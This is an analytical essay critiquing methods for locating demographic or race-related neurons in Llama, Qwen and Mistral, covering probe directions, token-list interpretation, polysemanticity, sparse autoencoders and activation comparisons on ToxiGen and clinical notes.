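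Models like Llama also apply a final normalization layer before the unembedding matrix. It divides the residual stream by its root mean square and multiplies each dimension by a learned number, the gain. Some software returns the last hidden state only after this step. Neurons don't write directly to the normalized space, so a researcher who trains a probe on that output has to multiply the probe's weights by the gains before taking cosines. With gains of 2 and 0.5, a probe that learned (1, 1) corresponds to (2, 0.5) in the residual stream, and the cosine for a neuron that writes (0, 1) drops from 0.71 to 0.24. The contribution formula must also divide each activation by the root mean square at its token position. Hu and colleagues say they used the final-layer residual stream, but not whether they took it before or after the normalization, or whether they standardized it.

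### Other directions and other scores

The simplest alternative to a trained probe is the difference of means, which is the average of h over texts about one group minus its average over texts about the other. It needs no penalty and estimates the pattern directly. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) compared such directions with trained ones by reflecting the hidden state across a plane perpendicular to each direction. The reflections changed the models' output significantly more with the difference of means than with logistic regression or a linear discriminant, although the effects were more random in earlier layers.

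A researcher who already has a probe can correct it instead. Haufe and colleagues proved that multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the data turns a filter into its pattern:

pattern ∝ Σ_h w = Cov(h, w · h)

The right-hand side is the covariance of each dimension with the probe's score, so it can be computed without the full matrix. In the two-dimensional example, if s has variance 1 and the independent noise n has variance q, the covariance matrix has rows (1 + q, q) and (q, q). Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, 0), which is the signal's vector, for any q. In the simulated recordings, the corrected weights correlated with the true pattern at 0.96 to 0.99.

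Sadeghi and Becker show that, for two groups and an ideal linear discriminant, the correction gives exactly the direction of the difference of means, so someone with labeled texts might as well subtract the means. The correction is more useful for a probe that somebody else trained, because computing the covariance takes texts but no labels. If the probe's score still contains noise, the corrected pattern will too. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, which applies the correction to brain recordings, uses only the size of the corrected values, because regularization and correlations between sources can still affect their sign. A neuron search can't discard signs so easily, since they determine whether a neuron writes toward a group or away from it.

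Both remedies replace the direction, but a cosine with a better direction still ignores activations. The following table scores four neurons in the two-dimensional example, with the group means of s one unit apart:

| Neuron writes | Its activation | Cosine with probe (1, −1) | Cosine with difference of means (1, 0) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | follows the group | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
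| (1, 0) | constant | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, −1) | constant | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | follows the noise | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |

Changing the direction excludes the constant neuron that writes (0, −1) but selects the neuron that writes noise, which the probe direction correctly excluded. Only measuring each neuron's contribution selects just the neuron that carries the group signal.

Ranking neurons by contribution still requires choosing a direction. With the probe direction, a neuron's contribution is how much it adds to the probe's score. With the difference of means, it is how much the neuron adds to the actual gap between the groups, and the contributions of all neurons, attention and the embedding sum to the whole gap. Reporting both would be natural.

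A single direction may also be too simple. When Yang and colleagues replaced their toxicity probe for GPT-2 medium with three directions, most output vectors aligned inconsistently with them, and the same vector could point toward toxicity along one direction and away from it along another. Race could well behave similarly, because Hu and colleagues found separate neurons for group names, countries and surnames.

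### The case for the alignment score

Once the probe is trained, scoring all 57,344 neurons in Llama's last four layers for alignment takes only one matrix multiplication per group and no further texts. The researcher can also record the activations needed to measure contributions while running the model on labeled texts to train the probe, which reduces alignment's computational advantage. But contributions should be measured on fresh texts, because the probe has also fitted sampling noise in its training data.

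A weight-based score doesn't depend on a neuron's activations, which can also be an advantage. A contribution describes a neuron's role in one dataset. If none of the texts mention the Caribbean, a neuron that writes "Jamaica" and "Trinidad" will probably contribute almost nothing, but a weight-based score can still find it. That neuron may matter a great deal on other texts.

The strongest argument for the score is that it finds readable neurons even from poor directions. Ranking neurons against Qwen's unreadable ToxiGen direction for Black people still produced one whose top tokens are nearly all forms of "black". Llama's direction for Latinos is almost as hard to read, and it led to a neuron with "Spanish", "Hispanic" and "Mexican" among its top tokens. Noise cancelling in the probe would explain this, since it can make a direction's top tokens unreadable while leaving the direction partly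 aligned with neurons that write the signal. The token filter is partly responsible for these results, but a random direction would rarely put such a neuron among the candidates.

Yang and colleagues provide some further support. They reduced toxicity by changing the activations of about half of all neurons by 1% each. Choosing those neurons by cosine similarity worked best, although other ways of choosing them gave similar results. Their selection was also much larger than the top 20 neurons.

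Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss neurons that contribute through "more complex, nonlinear interactions". The contribution formula shows that the method can also miss neurons whose effect is entirely linear, if their alignment is weak and their activation difference is large. Recording activations for every neuron in the searched layers, not just the candidates, would show how many such linear neurons the method misses.

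## Reading neurons through their tokens, and polysemantic neurons

The appendix to Hu and colleagues' paper lists the 20 tokens that each selected neuron promotes most. These lists are the main evidence for whether a neuron has anything to do with a group, because ranking neurons by cosine similarity produces a top 20 for any direction. Some of the lists are clearly related to a group. Llama's neuron 13826, selected for Black people, has "African", "Afro", "Africa" and "blacks" among its top tokens. Qwen's neuron 217, selected for Asian people, promotes forms of "Asia" and "Asian" in English, Chinese (亚洲) and Japanese. Llama's neuron 14299 promotes almost only Chinese surnames, such as "Huang", "Wang" and "Zhang".

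### The mixed lists

Many of the other lists mix tokens that fit the group with tokens that don't. The table separates the two kinds for some of these lists. This sorting is my interpretation of the published lists, and another reader might sort some tokens differently.

| Neuron | Kept for | Tokens that fit | Other tokens in the same top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1186 | Native American | native, natives | energy, 能源 (energy), supply, nice |
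| Llama 6893 | Native American | colonial, colonies | colon, Colonel, Colin, colore |
| Qwen 9876 | Latino | Spanish, Hispanic, Brazil | 贵州 (Guizhou), 湘 (Hunan), 贵阳 (Guiyang) |
| Qwen 2240 | Black | black, blacks | 黑色 (the color black), 黑白 (black-and-white), blacklist |
| Qwen 16570 | Asian | 习近平 (Xi Jinping) | habit, accustomed, 习俗 (custom) |
| Qwen 10048 | Black | Kenya, 南非 (South Africa) | ctx, context |
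| Qwen 5187 | Asian | Chinese, Korean, Vietnamese | Italian, Irish, Greek, Mexican |
| Mistral 8986 | Asian | Asia | Ash, ox, Async |

Llama's neuron 1186 has eight forms of "native" and eight of "energy" among its tokens, and "energy" is second on the list. In the main text, Hu and colleagues print only four of these tokens, all forms of "native", so the "energy" tokens appear only in the appendix. They also leave the Chinese provinces out of the main-text entry for Qwen's neuron 18125, another neuron kept for Latinos. The main-text entries have therefore gone through three selections: the ranking, the token filter, and the choice of which tokens to print.

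Some of the mixtures come from spelling. Seven of the 20 tokens for Llama's neuron 6893 are about colonies, and Hu and colleagues count it among the neurons with colonial terminology, which they regard as a historically harmful association. The token "Colon" could begin a longer word like "colonists", but "Colonel", "Colin" and "icolon" (the end of "semicolon") resemble the colonial words only in spelling. Qwen's neuron 16570 is included because of the character 习, which is Xi Jinping's surname and also the first character of the Chinese word for habit. Fourteen of its 20 tokens are about habits or customs. One of Mistral's neurons for White patients, found with the probe for indirect cues, promotes "Russian" but also "Russell", "rust", "ruin" and "Ruth".

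Other neurons seem to represent something broader than the group. Of those kept for Asian people, Qwen's 5187 promotes nationalities in general, with 11 of its 20 tokens naming people who aren't Asian, Llama's 5272 promotes continents, and Llama's 12566 promotes the compass direction "east". Mistral's 13186, kept for Black people, also has six forms of "white" among its tokens. If a prompt asks the model to choose between White and Black, the neuron's effect depends on how much more it promotes one word than the other, and we can't tell that from its presence on the list for "Black".

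No common spelling or category explains the mixture of tokens for Llama's neuron 1186 or Qwen's neuron 9876. "Guizhou" and "Hunan" have no obvious connection to "Spanish", but they appear in both 9876 and 18125. This may be because Qwen's unembedding vectors for these words are similar, in which case almost any vector that promotes "Spanish" would also promote "Guizhou". The cosines between the unembedding vectors would show whether they are similar, and can be computed without running the model on any text.

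The Native American lists are the weakest. Of the seven neurons kept for this group across the three models, four promote "native" and three promote colonial or imperial words. None has the full name of a tribe among its top tokens. "Native" also describes plants, speakers and phone apps, and Qwen's neuron 3458 seems closer to these uses, with "natural", "naturally" and 天然 (natural) on its list.

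It is also hard to infer a harmful association from a token list. The list for Qwen's neuron 10230 has "African" and "Africans" alongside eight forms of "slave" and "slavery", and Hu and colleagues take such lists as evidence that harmful associations are embedded in the models. The list does show that the neuron promotes both sets of words together. But both also appear in histories of the slave trade, and if the neuron is active only on those, the words it promotes are appropriate. It would be worrying if the neuron made "slave" more likely in a text about present-day Nigeria, and the only way to check is to run the model on such texts.

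### How much the token filter decides

For the probes trained on ToxiGen, the toxic statements about minority groups, the appendix lists 26 neurons that passed the filter:

| Model | Asian | Black | Latino | Native American | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

The main text adds two neurons per model for Middle Eastern people, who are missing from the appendix lists. (The appendix also describes the ToxiGen probe as four-way. The reported accuracy of about 75% may therefore come from a probe without a Middle Eastern class, for which guessing would give 25%.)

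If Hu and colleagues took 20 candidates per group, they started with 240 neurons and kept these 26, so whoever read the tokens rejected about nine in ten. They don't report how many of a neuron's tokens had to fit, how many people read the lists, or whether the readers agreed. The neurons that passed suggest the standard was low. For example, Mistral's neuron 8986 passed with two fitting tokens out of about 20, "Asia" and "asia".

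The readers also knew which group they were looking for. This probably matters a lot for lists like that of Qwen's neuron 16596, which includes "Ken", "Nam", "Liber", "Bot", "Tanz", "Burk", "Chad" and "Jordan". A reader who expects Africa will see Kenya, Namibia, Liberia, Botswana, Tanzania and Burkina Faso, while one who doesn't might see a few first names and some word fragments. It would be fairer to show readers the lists without naming the group and ask them to write a label. They would presumably label Qwen's neuron 2240 "the word black".

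Qwen's unreadable "Black" direction is a good test of what the filter adds. Its top tokens include a piece of HTML, "Rudd", "SingleOrDefault", and the Chinese words for "steps" and "corresponding". Hu and colleagues write that the learned directions align closely with their target categories in all three models, but the main-text table of directions omits this one. Neuron 2240, which was found using this direction, does appear in the main-text table of neurons.

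The unreadable ToxiGen direction contributed to this result along with the filter, because it carried some information about which neurons promote "black". The probe for direct cues in clinical notes led to eight Qwen neurons that passed the filter for Black people, including neuron 2240. If the ToxiGen candidates had been 20 random neurons out of the 75,776 in the last four layers, the chance of including at least one of those eight would be about 0.2%. Even if 100 neurons in those layers could pass, the chance of including at least one would be under 3%.

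In Mistral, by contrast, the Latino direction has "Mexico", "Salvador", "Colombia" and "Chile" among its top tokens, but no Latino neuron passed. Perhaps many neurons each write a little of that direction, or the neurons that write it are in earlier layers. Either way, a direction's readability doesn't predict how many readable neurons the search finds.

### Superposition

A language model has to represent a very large number of features, the term researchers use for things like individual countries, surnames, grammatical constructions and topics. A layer of Llama could hold 14,336 features if each had its own neuron, and the residual stream could hold 4,096 if each had its own direction at right angles to all the others. With superposition, the directions overlap, so many more features fit. This works because most features are absent from most texts.

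A small example shows why rarity matters. Take a layer with only two neurons and three features, and represent the features by three vectors at 120 degrees to one another:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

When only the first feature is present, the layer's state is f₁. We read each feature by taking the dot product of the state with that feature's vector and setting negative results to zero. This correctly gives 1 for the first feature and 0 for the other two. When the first two features are present together, the state is (0.5, 0.87), and we get 0.5 for each instead of 1. The method fails only when features occur together. If each feature independently occurs in 1% of texts, only about 1% of the texts that contain any of them contain more than one. A layer that assigned one neuron to each of two features would never confuse them, but it could not represent the third.

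The first neuron in this example has the value 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the other two. Its value is nonzero for all three, so it is polysemantic.

High-dimensional spaces have far more room for nearly orthogonal directions. If you draw 100,000 random directions in Llama's residual stream, 24 times its number of dimensions, there is roughly an even chance that no two have a cosine above 0.1 in absolute value. Any two would then interfere very little, and training can presumably find better arrangements than random ones.

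It is unknown whether superposition explains Llama's neuron 1186. But "native" and "energy" would be expected to share a neuron, because few sentences are about both.

### What a shared neuron does to the alignment score

Suppose a neuron's output vector is the sum of k unrelated meanings of equal strength, each along its own unit vector at right angles to the rest, and the probe direction is exactly one of these meanings. The alignment score is then

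cos = 1 / √k

The score is 0.71 for a neuron with two equal meanings, 0.32 for one with ten, and 0.10 for one with a hundred. The twentieth-best neuron in Llama for a random direction would score about 0.053, so a neuron with over 300 equal meanings could still make the top 20 if the other neurons matched the probe no better than chance. The ranking puts purer neurons first, but if there are few of them, mixed neurons fill the remaining places. The score doesn't distinguish a neuron that writes one meaning weakly aligned with the probe from one that writes ten meanings, one of them perfectly aligned.

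The alignment score ignores activations, so a neuron can score highly because it promotes "native" but be active because of "energy". When it is active on a text about power stations, it adds its whole output vector, including the part that promotes "native". This needn't lead to mistakes, because other neurons can cancel the unwanted part. Suppose neuron A promotes "energy" and "native" equally, with a dot product of 0.5 for each, while neuron B promotes "energy" by 0.5 and suppresses "native" by 0.5. If both have an activation of 2, then before rescaling, neuron A multiplies the probability of "native" by 2.7 and neuron B multiplies it by 0.37, so the two effects cancel. Together they multiply the probability of "energy" by 7.4. A researcher who looked only at neuron A would see a "Native American neuron" active on a text about power stations, although the combined output of the two neurons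 doesn't promote "native".

The sign of the activation complicates this further. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Llama-3.1-8B's neurons separately for positive and negative activations, and the two descriptions often have little in common. One neuron is positive on the English pronoun "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Another helps choose between "has" and "have", but its automatic description mentions Chinese names for positive activations and common English words like "all" for negative ones. Someone searching for demographic neurons could easily label it "Chinese names" and miss its role in grammar. Hu and colleagues print only the tokens at the top of each list, although the average activation was negative for several of their neuron groups.

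### Why lists and top examples mislead

A list of top tokens always has 20 entries, however weakly the neuron promotes them. Without the scores, a neuron that doubles the probability of "African" looks the same as one that raises it by 1%. The entries also aren't independent. Nearly all of the top tokens for Qwen's neuron 2240 are "black" with different capitalization, prefixes and scripts. Such tokens are likely to have similar unembedding vectors, so a neuron that promotes one will tend to promote the rest. Twenty matching tokens may therefore provide little more evidence about the neuron than one or two would.

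The usual alternative is to collect the texts that activate a neuron most and look for what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that this can be badly misleading. They ran BERT, an older language model that turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, on 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. For each "neuron", meaning one of the 768 numbers, they looked at the ten sentences with the highest values in each source.

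Neuron 221 seemed to have a very clear meaning in each of three sources, but a different one each time, so anyone who looked at only one source would have been confident in a wrong interpretation. On the Quora questions, its top sentences asked what a particular song means. On one of the Wikipedia sets, they were about historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

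Bolukbasi and colleagues then had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. The annotators knew which source the sentences came from, but not whether a set belonged to a neuron, a random direction, or a random sample. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across the four sources, a neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. So a clear pattern in the top examples shows that the sentences weren't grouped by chance, but it doesn't show that the neuron is a meaningful unit, since random directions produce patterns about as often.

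Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences get similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close together and resemble one another. Each of the four sources also occupies its own region of the space, distinct enough that a linear classifier could tell them apart accurately. As a result, the furthest sentences in one region have nothing to do with the furthest in another. They call a direction that has meaning within only one source a dataset-level concept. They also checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent along a neuron's range of values. Within a single source, this held for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, but only 7.4% of pairs showed the pattern in both the novels and the question-answering set drawn from Wikipedia.

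The 80% and 82% may not apply to demographic neurons, because BERT's 768 numbers are coordinates of its running vector, equivalent to single dimensions of the residual stream. An MLP layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron's input separately, which encourages features to line up with individual neurons. There is much less reason for features to line up with coordinates of the running vector, so it is unsurprising that those coordinates did no better than random directions. The problem with narrow sources does apply to demographic neurons. ToxiGen and hospital notes are both very narrow, and a neuron that distinguishes groups in toxic statements may do something quite different in other text.

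Token readings partly avoid the problem because they come from the weights and don't change with the dataset. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* makes a related argument about neurons that predict a specific token.

According to the paper (2024), such a neuron is likely to behave the same way in any context. The paper draws each neuron's top examples from at least two parts of a varied collection of text, but acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations only in one kind of text. The late neurons that Hu and colleagues found probably do behave the same way across contexts, and 2240 may well promote "black" wherever it is active. But a neuron that consistently promotes this word does not necessarily track a group of people, because "black" often doesn't refer to people.

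### How to test a label

To test a neuron's label, a researcher can run the model on a large amount of ordinary text from several sources, record the neuron's activation at every token, and sample passages from the whole range of activations, including the middle and the negative end. The researcher can then measure how well the label fits by calculating the share of high activations that occur in text about the group and the share of text about the group that produces high activations.

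The share of a neuron's high activations that fit its label depends heavily on the choice of text. For example, a neuron might be highly active on 90% of mentions of Black people and 5% of mentions of the color black. If a sample of ordinary text contains 100 mentions of the people and 2,000 of the color, the neuron is highly active 90 times for the people and 100 times for the color, so the label "Black people" fits less than half of its high activations. In a dataset of statements about ethnic groups, where "black" rarely means the color, the same label would fit nearly all of them.

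Testing a neuron with counter-examples takes less work. The test compares the neuron's response to sentences that use the promoted word in another sense with its response to closely matched sentences about the group. For Qwen's neuron 2240, the counter-examples could include "black coffee", "a black coat" and "blacklist". A better one, from clinical notes, is "black stools", a sign of internal bleeding. For Llama's neuron 6893, "colon cancer" could be used, and for 1186, "native plants" and "energy supply". The opposite test uses text about the group that avoids the word, such as a biography of a Black scientist that never mentions race. If a neuron responds to "black coffee" but not to the biography, it is responding to the word rather than the group.

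Such a neuron could still be relevant to bias. If a prompt asks for a patient's race and "Black" is one of the options, a neuron that promotes the word can change the answer. But it would be misleading to say that the neuron represents Black people.

### Neurons or learned features

If superposition is common, the natural conclusion is that neurons are the wrong units to study. Sparse autoencoders are the best-known attempt to find better ones. A sparse autoencoder takes a vector x from inside the model and computes

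f = g(W(x − b) + c)

where W is a learned matrix, b and c are learned constants, and g is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. A second matrix rebuilds x from f. The vector f is much longer than x, and training keeps most of its entries at zero. For Llama-3.1-8B, an autoencoder eight times as wide as the residual stream has 32,768 units. With so many units and so few active at once, "native" and "energy" can in principle each get their own, which is precisely what a shared neuron denies them. Shabalin and Piotrowski's test with two-word phrases, in which transcoder units did far better than neurons, favors learned units too.

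Arora and colleagues argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. They looked for circuits, small sets of units that account for a model's behavior on a task, and asked whether neurons need larger circuits than autoencoder units do. The task was subject–verb agreement. Given "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". To score each unit, they multiplied the difference in its activation between the singular and plural versions of a sentence by an estimate of how strongly the unit affects the gap between the two verbs' logits. They kept the units with the highest scores, replaced the activations of all the others by their averages, and measured

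faithfulness = (gap with only the circuit − gap with nothing) / (gap with the full model − gap with nothing)

If the gap is 4 for the full model, 0 with every unit averaged out, and 3.6 with only the circuit intact, the faithfulness is 0.9. They also averaged out only the circuit and checked that the preference disappeared.

In Llama-3.1-8B, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both measures, which is about as few as with autoencoder units. This count treats the same neuron at two token positions as two neurons. The scores came from 300 sentence pairs, and the test used 40 others. Results for two Gemma models were similar. According to Arora and colleagues, earlier comparisons favored autoencoders partly because they used the wrong baseline. Those comparisons treated the coordinates of the MLP layer's output as the neurons, and circuits made of those need about a hundred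 times as many units as circuits made of actual neuron activations. The rest of the gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to a better scoring method.

They also list drawbacks of autoencoders. The reconstructed vector never exactly matches the original, and the leftover error has no interpretation. Training can also split one concept over several units, or make a specific unit activate in place of a general one. For example, a unit for Black people might fail to activate on a text about Jamaicans because a Jamaica unit activates instead.

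In a second experiment, the model had to answer questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, the method found 257 neurons, and Arora and colleagues picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions were especially meaningful. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. Changing the activations of the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state, and changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the top answer. For most questions in a set of 50 like this one, changing a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

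This is good evidence that neurons can be useful units and that a single one can matter, but weaker evidence that neurons have single meanings. Most of a neuron's other meanings never come up in sentences about secretaries and cars, so a small circuit can work well with polysemantic neurons. The 23 hand-picked neurons are only 9% of those in the Dallas circuit, which makes them a selection of readable neurons much like the one Hu and colleagues' filter produced. One neuron in the group for saying "Austin" has a description about words ending in "un".

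It gives even less support to ranking neurons by alignment. Arora and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, using their activations on real sentences, and these neurons were spread fairly evenly across the model's layers. Researchers could apply the same method to demographics, using pairs of clinical notes that differ only in the cue to the patient's race and taking the gap between two race labels as the quantity to explain.

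The choice between neurons and learned features is also easier to test for demographics than in general. Trained autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B already exist, and Arora and colleagues used them. A researcher could find the autoencoder features most active on mentions of Native Americans, read their top tokens, and test them on the same counter-examples as neuron 1186. If the features don't activate on either power stations or native plants while 1186 activates on both, that would be a strong reason to prefer the features.

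## Comparing activations across demographic groups

A neuron whose top tokens are "Spanish" and "Hispanic" is not necessarily more active on texts about Latinos. Hu and colleagues therefore ran the models on texts about each group and recorded the activations of the neurons that passed their token filter. They averaged the activations of each group's neurons over the texts about each group and arranged the averages in a grid, with a row for each set of neurons and a column for each set of texts. If the neurons respond to their own groups, the highest value in each row should be on the diagonal, where the neurons and texts are for the same group.

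### The ToxiGen heatmap

For ToxiGen, the first version of the paper includes one such grid per model, as a heatmap. The table below condenses the three grids. The first number in each cell is the neurons' average activation on texts about their own group, and the second is the mean of their averages on the other groups.

| Neurons kept for | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
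| Asian | 0.05 / −0.17 | −0.08 / −0.47 | −0.18 / −0.13 |
| Black | 0.18 / 0.00 | 0.05 / 0.04 | 0.12 / −0.06 |
| Latino | 0.83 / 0.10 | 0.71 / 0.20 | no neurons |
| Native American | −0.05 / −0.12 | −0.04 / −0.08 | 0.16 / −0.08 |
| Middle Eastern | 0.90 / 0.06 | 1.23 / −0.09 | 0.15 / −0.09 |

The Latino neurons are clearly most active on texts about Latinos, with values of 0.83 in Llama and 0.71 in Qwen. The diagonal values, which show how active each group's neurons are on texts about that group, are weak or negative for Asian and Native American neurons, except for Native Americans in Mistral. The first version of the paper nevertheless concluded that the diagonal pattern "validates our neuron identification method". The revision drops the Middle Eastern group from the comparison and describes the pattern as partial.

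Without that group, the heatmap loses its two highest values, 0.90 and 1.23. These were hard to interpret anyway, because Qwen's neurons for this group promote words like "religion", "Judaism" and "Muhammad" and may be responding to religion.

"Partial" seems about right. In 11 of the 14 rows, the neurons are most active on their own group. Chance would give about three, one per model. Without the Middle Eastern group, the count is 8 of 11. The exceptions are Mistral's Asian neurons and Qwen's Black and Native American neurons.

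The first version also stated that the Black neurons were consistently selective in all three models, which isn't true of Qwen. Qwen's Black set is a single neuron, 2240, whose top tokens are nearly all forms of "black". Its average activation is 0.05 on texts about Black people, the same as on texts about Middle Eastern people, and 0.06 on texts about Native Americans.

One possible reason is that a late neuron promoting "black" should be active when the model is predicting the word. In a statement that begins "black people are", all the later positions come after the word. Averaging over all positions would also dilute short bursts of activity. An activation of 5 at one token out of 25, with zero at the rest, averages 0.2.

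Hu and colleagues suggested that the Asian and Native American neurons were less selective because those groups appear less often in the training data. This is hard to believe for Asian people in Qwen's training data, since Qwen was developed in China. Qwen's Asian neurons are also clearly selective. They average −0.08 on texts about Asian people and −0.47 on the others, a larger gap than for the Black neurons in any of the three models. They looked less selective because their activations are negative on all the texts.

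### Why the level of an activation means little

We can compare a neuron's activations on different texts, but not the activations of different neurons, because each neuron has its own baseline and scale. Suppose we multiply a gated neuron's up vector u_j by 10 and divide its output vector v_j by 10. Every activation becomes ten times as large, but the product a_j(x) · v_j, which is all that the neuron adds to the residual stream, stays the same, so the model computes the same function. (Multiplying and dividing by −1 instead gives the sign reversal that Gerstner and Schütze point out.) So if one neuron has an activation of 0.83 and another has 0.05, we can't tell from these values which responds more strongly to its group.

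An invented example shows how badly raw averages can mislead. A researcher has selected two neurons, P and Q, for Asian people, and runs the model on 100 texts about Asian patients and 100 about White patients:

| | Neuron P | Neuron Q |
|---|---|---|
| Mean on texts about Asian patients | 6.0 | −0.1 |
| Mean on texts about White patients | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| Standard deviation across texts | 1.0 | 0.4 |
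| Difference of means | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Standardized difference | −0.2 | 2.0 |
| AUC | 0.44 | 0.92 |

Neuron Q separates the groups very well. Neuron P is slightly less active on texts about Asian patients than on the others, but the gap is only 1.4 times its standard error of 0.14, so it could easily be due to chance. A heatmap of raw means would still show P in bright red and Q in pale blue for texts about Asian patients, which could make P look like the more selective neuron. Averaging the two neurons gives 2.95 for Asian patients and 2.65 for White patients, which wrongly suggests that both are mildly selective.

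The standardized difference is the difference of means divided by the standard deviation across texts within a group:

d = (mean on A − mean on B) / s

Rescaling the neuron multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so d doesn't change. The AUC doesn't depend on the scale either, because it uses only the order of the activations. If the activations follow normal distributions with equal spread, the AUC equals Φ(d / √2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When activations have long tails, as real ones often do, computing the AUC directly from the texts is better.

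An AUC far below 0.5 is also informative. A neuron with an AUC of 0.08 distinguishes the groups as well as one with 0.92, but it is less active on its target group. If its output vector points toward that group, it pushes the residual stream away from the group when the text is about it. The AUC measures how reliably a neuron separates the groups, not how much it affects the model. A neuron can have an AUC of 0.99 even if its activation barely differs between the groups. Measuring its effect on the residual stream still requires the contribution formula.

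### Subtracting the overall mean

Researchers who study image models have a simple way to remove the baseline. Krug and Stober (2025), in *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models*, used neuron activation profiles, which subtract each neuron's average over all inputs from its average over one group:

profile of group G = mean activation on G − mean activation on all inputs

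In the example above, P's profile is −0.1 for Asian patients and Q's is +0.4, which puts them in the right order. In the heatmap, with all five groups counted equally, the subtraction changes the −0.08 for Qwen's Asian neurons to +0.31 and the 0.05 for its Black neuron to +0.01. The profile removes only the baseline, so researchers still have to divide by the standard deviation to compare neurons.

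Group sizes matter because the overall mean weights every input equally. Suppose a neuron averages 1 on 900 texts about White patients and 3 on 100 texts about Black patients. The overall mean is 1.2, and subtracting it gives profiles of −0.2 and +1.8, so the neuron appears to respond to texts about Black patients and hardly at all to texts about White patients. With equal group sizes, the profiles would be −1 and +1. Krug and Stober had this problem with photos of faces, in groups of 22 to 2,972, so they used at most 640 photos from any group.

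The groups were combinations of race, age and gender, 126 in all. Combined groups would also be useful for clinical notes, where a typical direct cue like "42 yo AA female" gives all three. If the Black patients in a sample are more often women than the White patients are, a neuron that responds to women will look like a neuron for Black people. Comparing Black women with White women of a similar age rules out gender as the explanation.

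### Activations on clinical notes

Hu and colleagues also compared activations on C-REACT sentences that contain only indirect cues. They gave each model a sentence, asked for the patient's race, and sorted the results by the patient's actual race and the model's answer. The table shows the average activations for patients whom the model classified correctly, in the order White / Black / Asian. "Direct" and "indirect" refer to the probe used to find the neurons.

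| Neurons | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian, direct | 6.04 / 5.71 / 3.86 | −0.53 / −0.57 / −0.55 | 0.22 / −0.15 / 0.19 |
| Black, direct | −0.74 / 0.83 / 0.27 | −1.07 / −1.97 / −0.96 | 0.82 / −0.07 / 0.41 |
| White, direct | −3.25 / −3.05 / −4.01 | 0.11 / 0.51 / 0.70 | 0.10 / −0.47 / 0.37 |
| Asian, indirect | −1.03 / −0.06 / −0.33 | 0.27 / 0.36 / 0.47 | no neurons |
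| Black, indirect | −0.57 / 3.30 / −0.78 | −0.01 / 0.04 / 0.03 | −0.56 / 0.19 / −0.44 |
| White, indirect | 0.36 / −1.24 / −1.31 | 0.22 / 0.01 / −0.01 | −0.01 / −0.27 / −0.32 |

Only one of the nine sets of direct neurons, Qwen's Black neurons, is most active on its own group, fewer than the three expected by chance. Qwen's Asian neurons average 6.04 on White patients and 3.86 on Asian patients. Llama's Black neurons average −1.07 on White patients and −1.97 on Black patients, so they subtract more of their output vectors from the stream when the patient is Black. Llama still classified those patients correctly, so other parts of the model must have outweighed any push these neurons gave toward the wrong answer.

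The indirect neurons do much better, with seven of the eight sets most active on their own group. Qwen's two Black neurons show the clearest difference, with an activation of 3.30 on Black patients and below zero on the other two groups. Some other gaps are tiny, such as 0.04 against 0.03 for Llama's Black neurons. The probe used to find the indirect neurons was also trained on sentences of this kind, which may inflate their results.

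The wording of the sentences and the prompts can explain this contrast. The sentences mention languages and countries, and most of the indirect neurons promote words for languages and countries. The direct neurons mostly promote racial terms, which appear in the prompts but not in the sentences. Every prompt lists the options White, Black or African American, and Asian, and ends with "Inferred Race or Ethnicity:", so at the last token the model is about to write one of these labels, whoever the patient is. A neuron that promotes "Asian" may well be active there even if the patient is Russian.

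The gap between the two datasets fits this explanation. Qwen's Asian neurons average between −0.67 and −0.08 on ToxiGen, but between 3.50 and 6.25 on the clinical prompts. Three neurons are in both sets, so either the clinical prompt raises the activations of those three or the four neurons found only in the clinical set account for the difference. To separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the patient's race, one could run the same prompt with a sentence that contains no cue to race, such as "Pt is resting comfortably", and subtract each neuron's activation on it.

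### Activation and misclassification

Using the full table of activations, Hu and colleagues also compared each model's mistakes with its most active neurons. Qwen's most common mistake was to classify White patients as Asian, and its Asian direct neurons were highly active in all conditions. Mistral's was to classify White patients as Black, and its Black direct neurons were the most active in most cases. They therefore suggested that neurons that are highly active in all conditions may help cause the bias, but noted that a neuron's activation doesn't perfectly predict the effect of altering it.

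The evidence would be more convincing if the neurons were more active when the model misclassified a patient. Qwen's Asian neurons average 5.85 on White patients classified as Asian, slightly less than the 6.04 on those classified correctly. Mistral's Black neurons average 0.89 on White patients classified as Black and 0.82 on those classified correctly, but without standard deviations we can't tell whether the difference is meaningful.

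A neuron that is equally active for every patient could still cause bias by pushing every answer toward "Asian" and changing the result in close cases. But other neurons may cancel this constant push, and a table of activations can't show whether they do.

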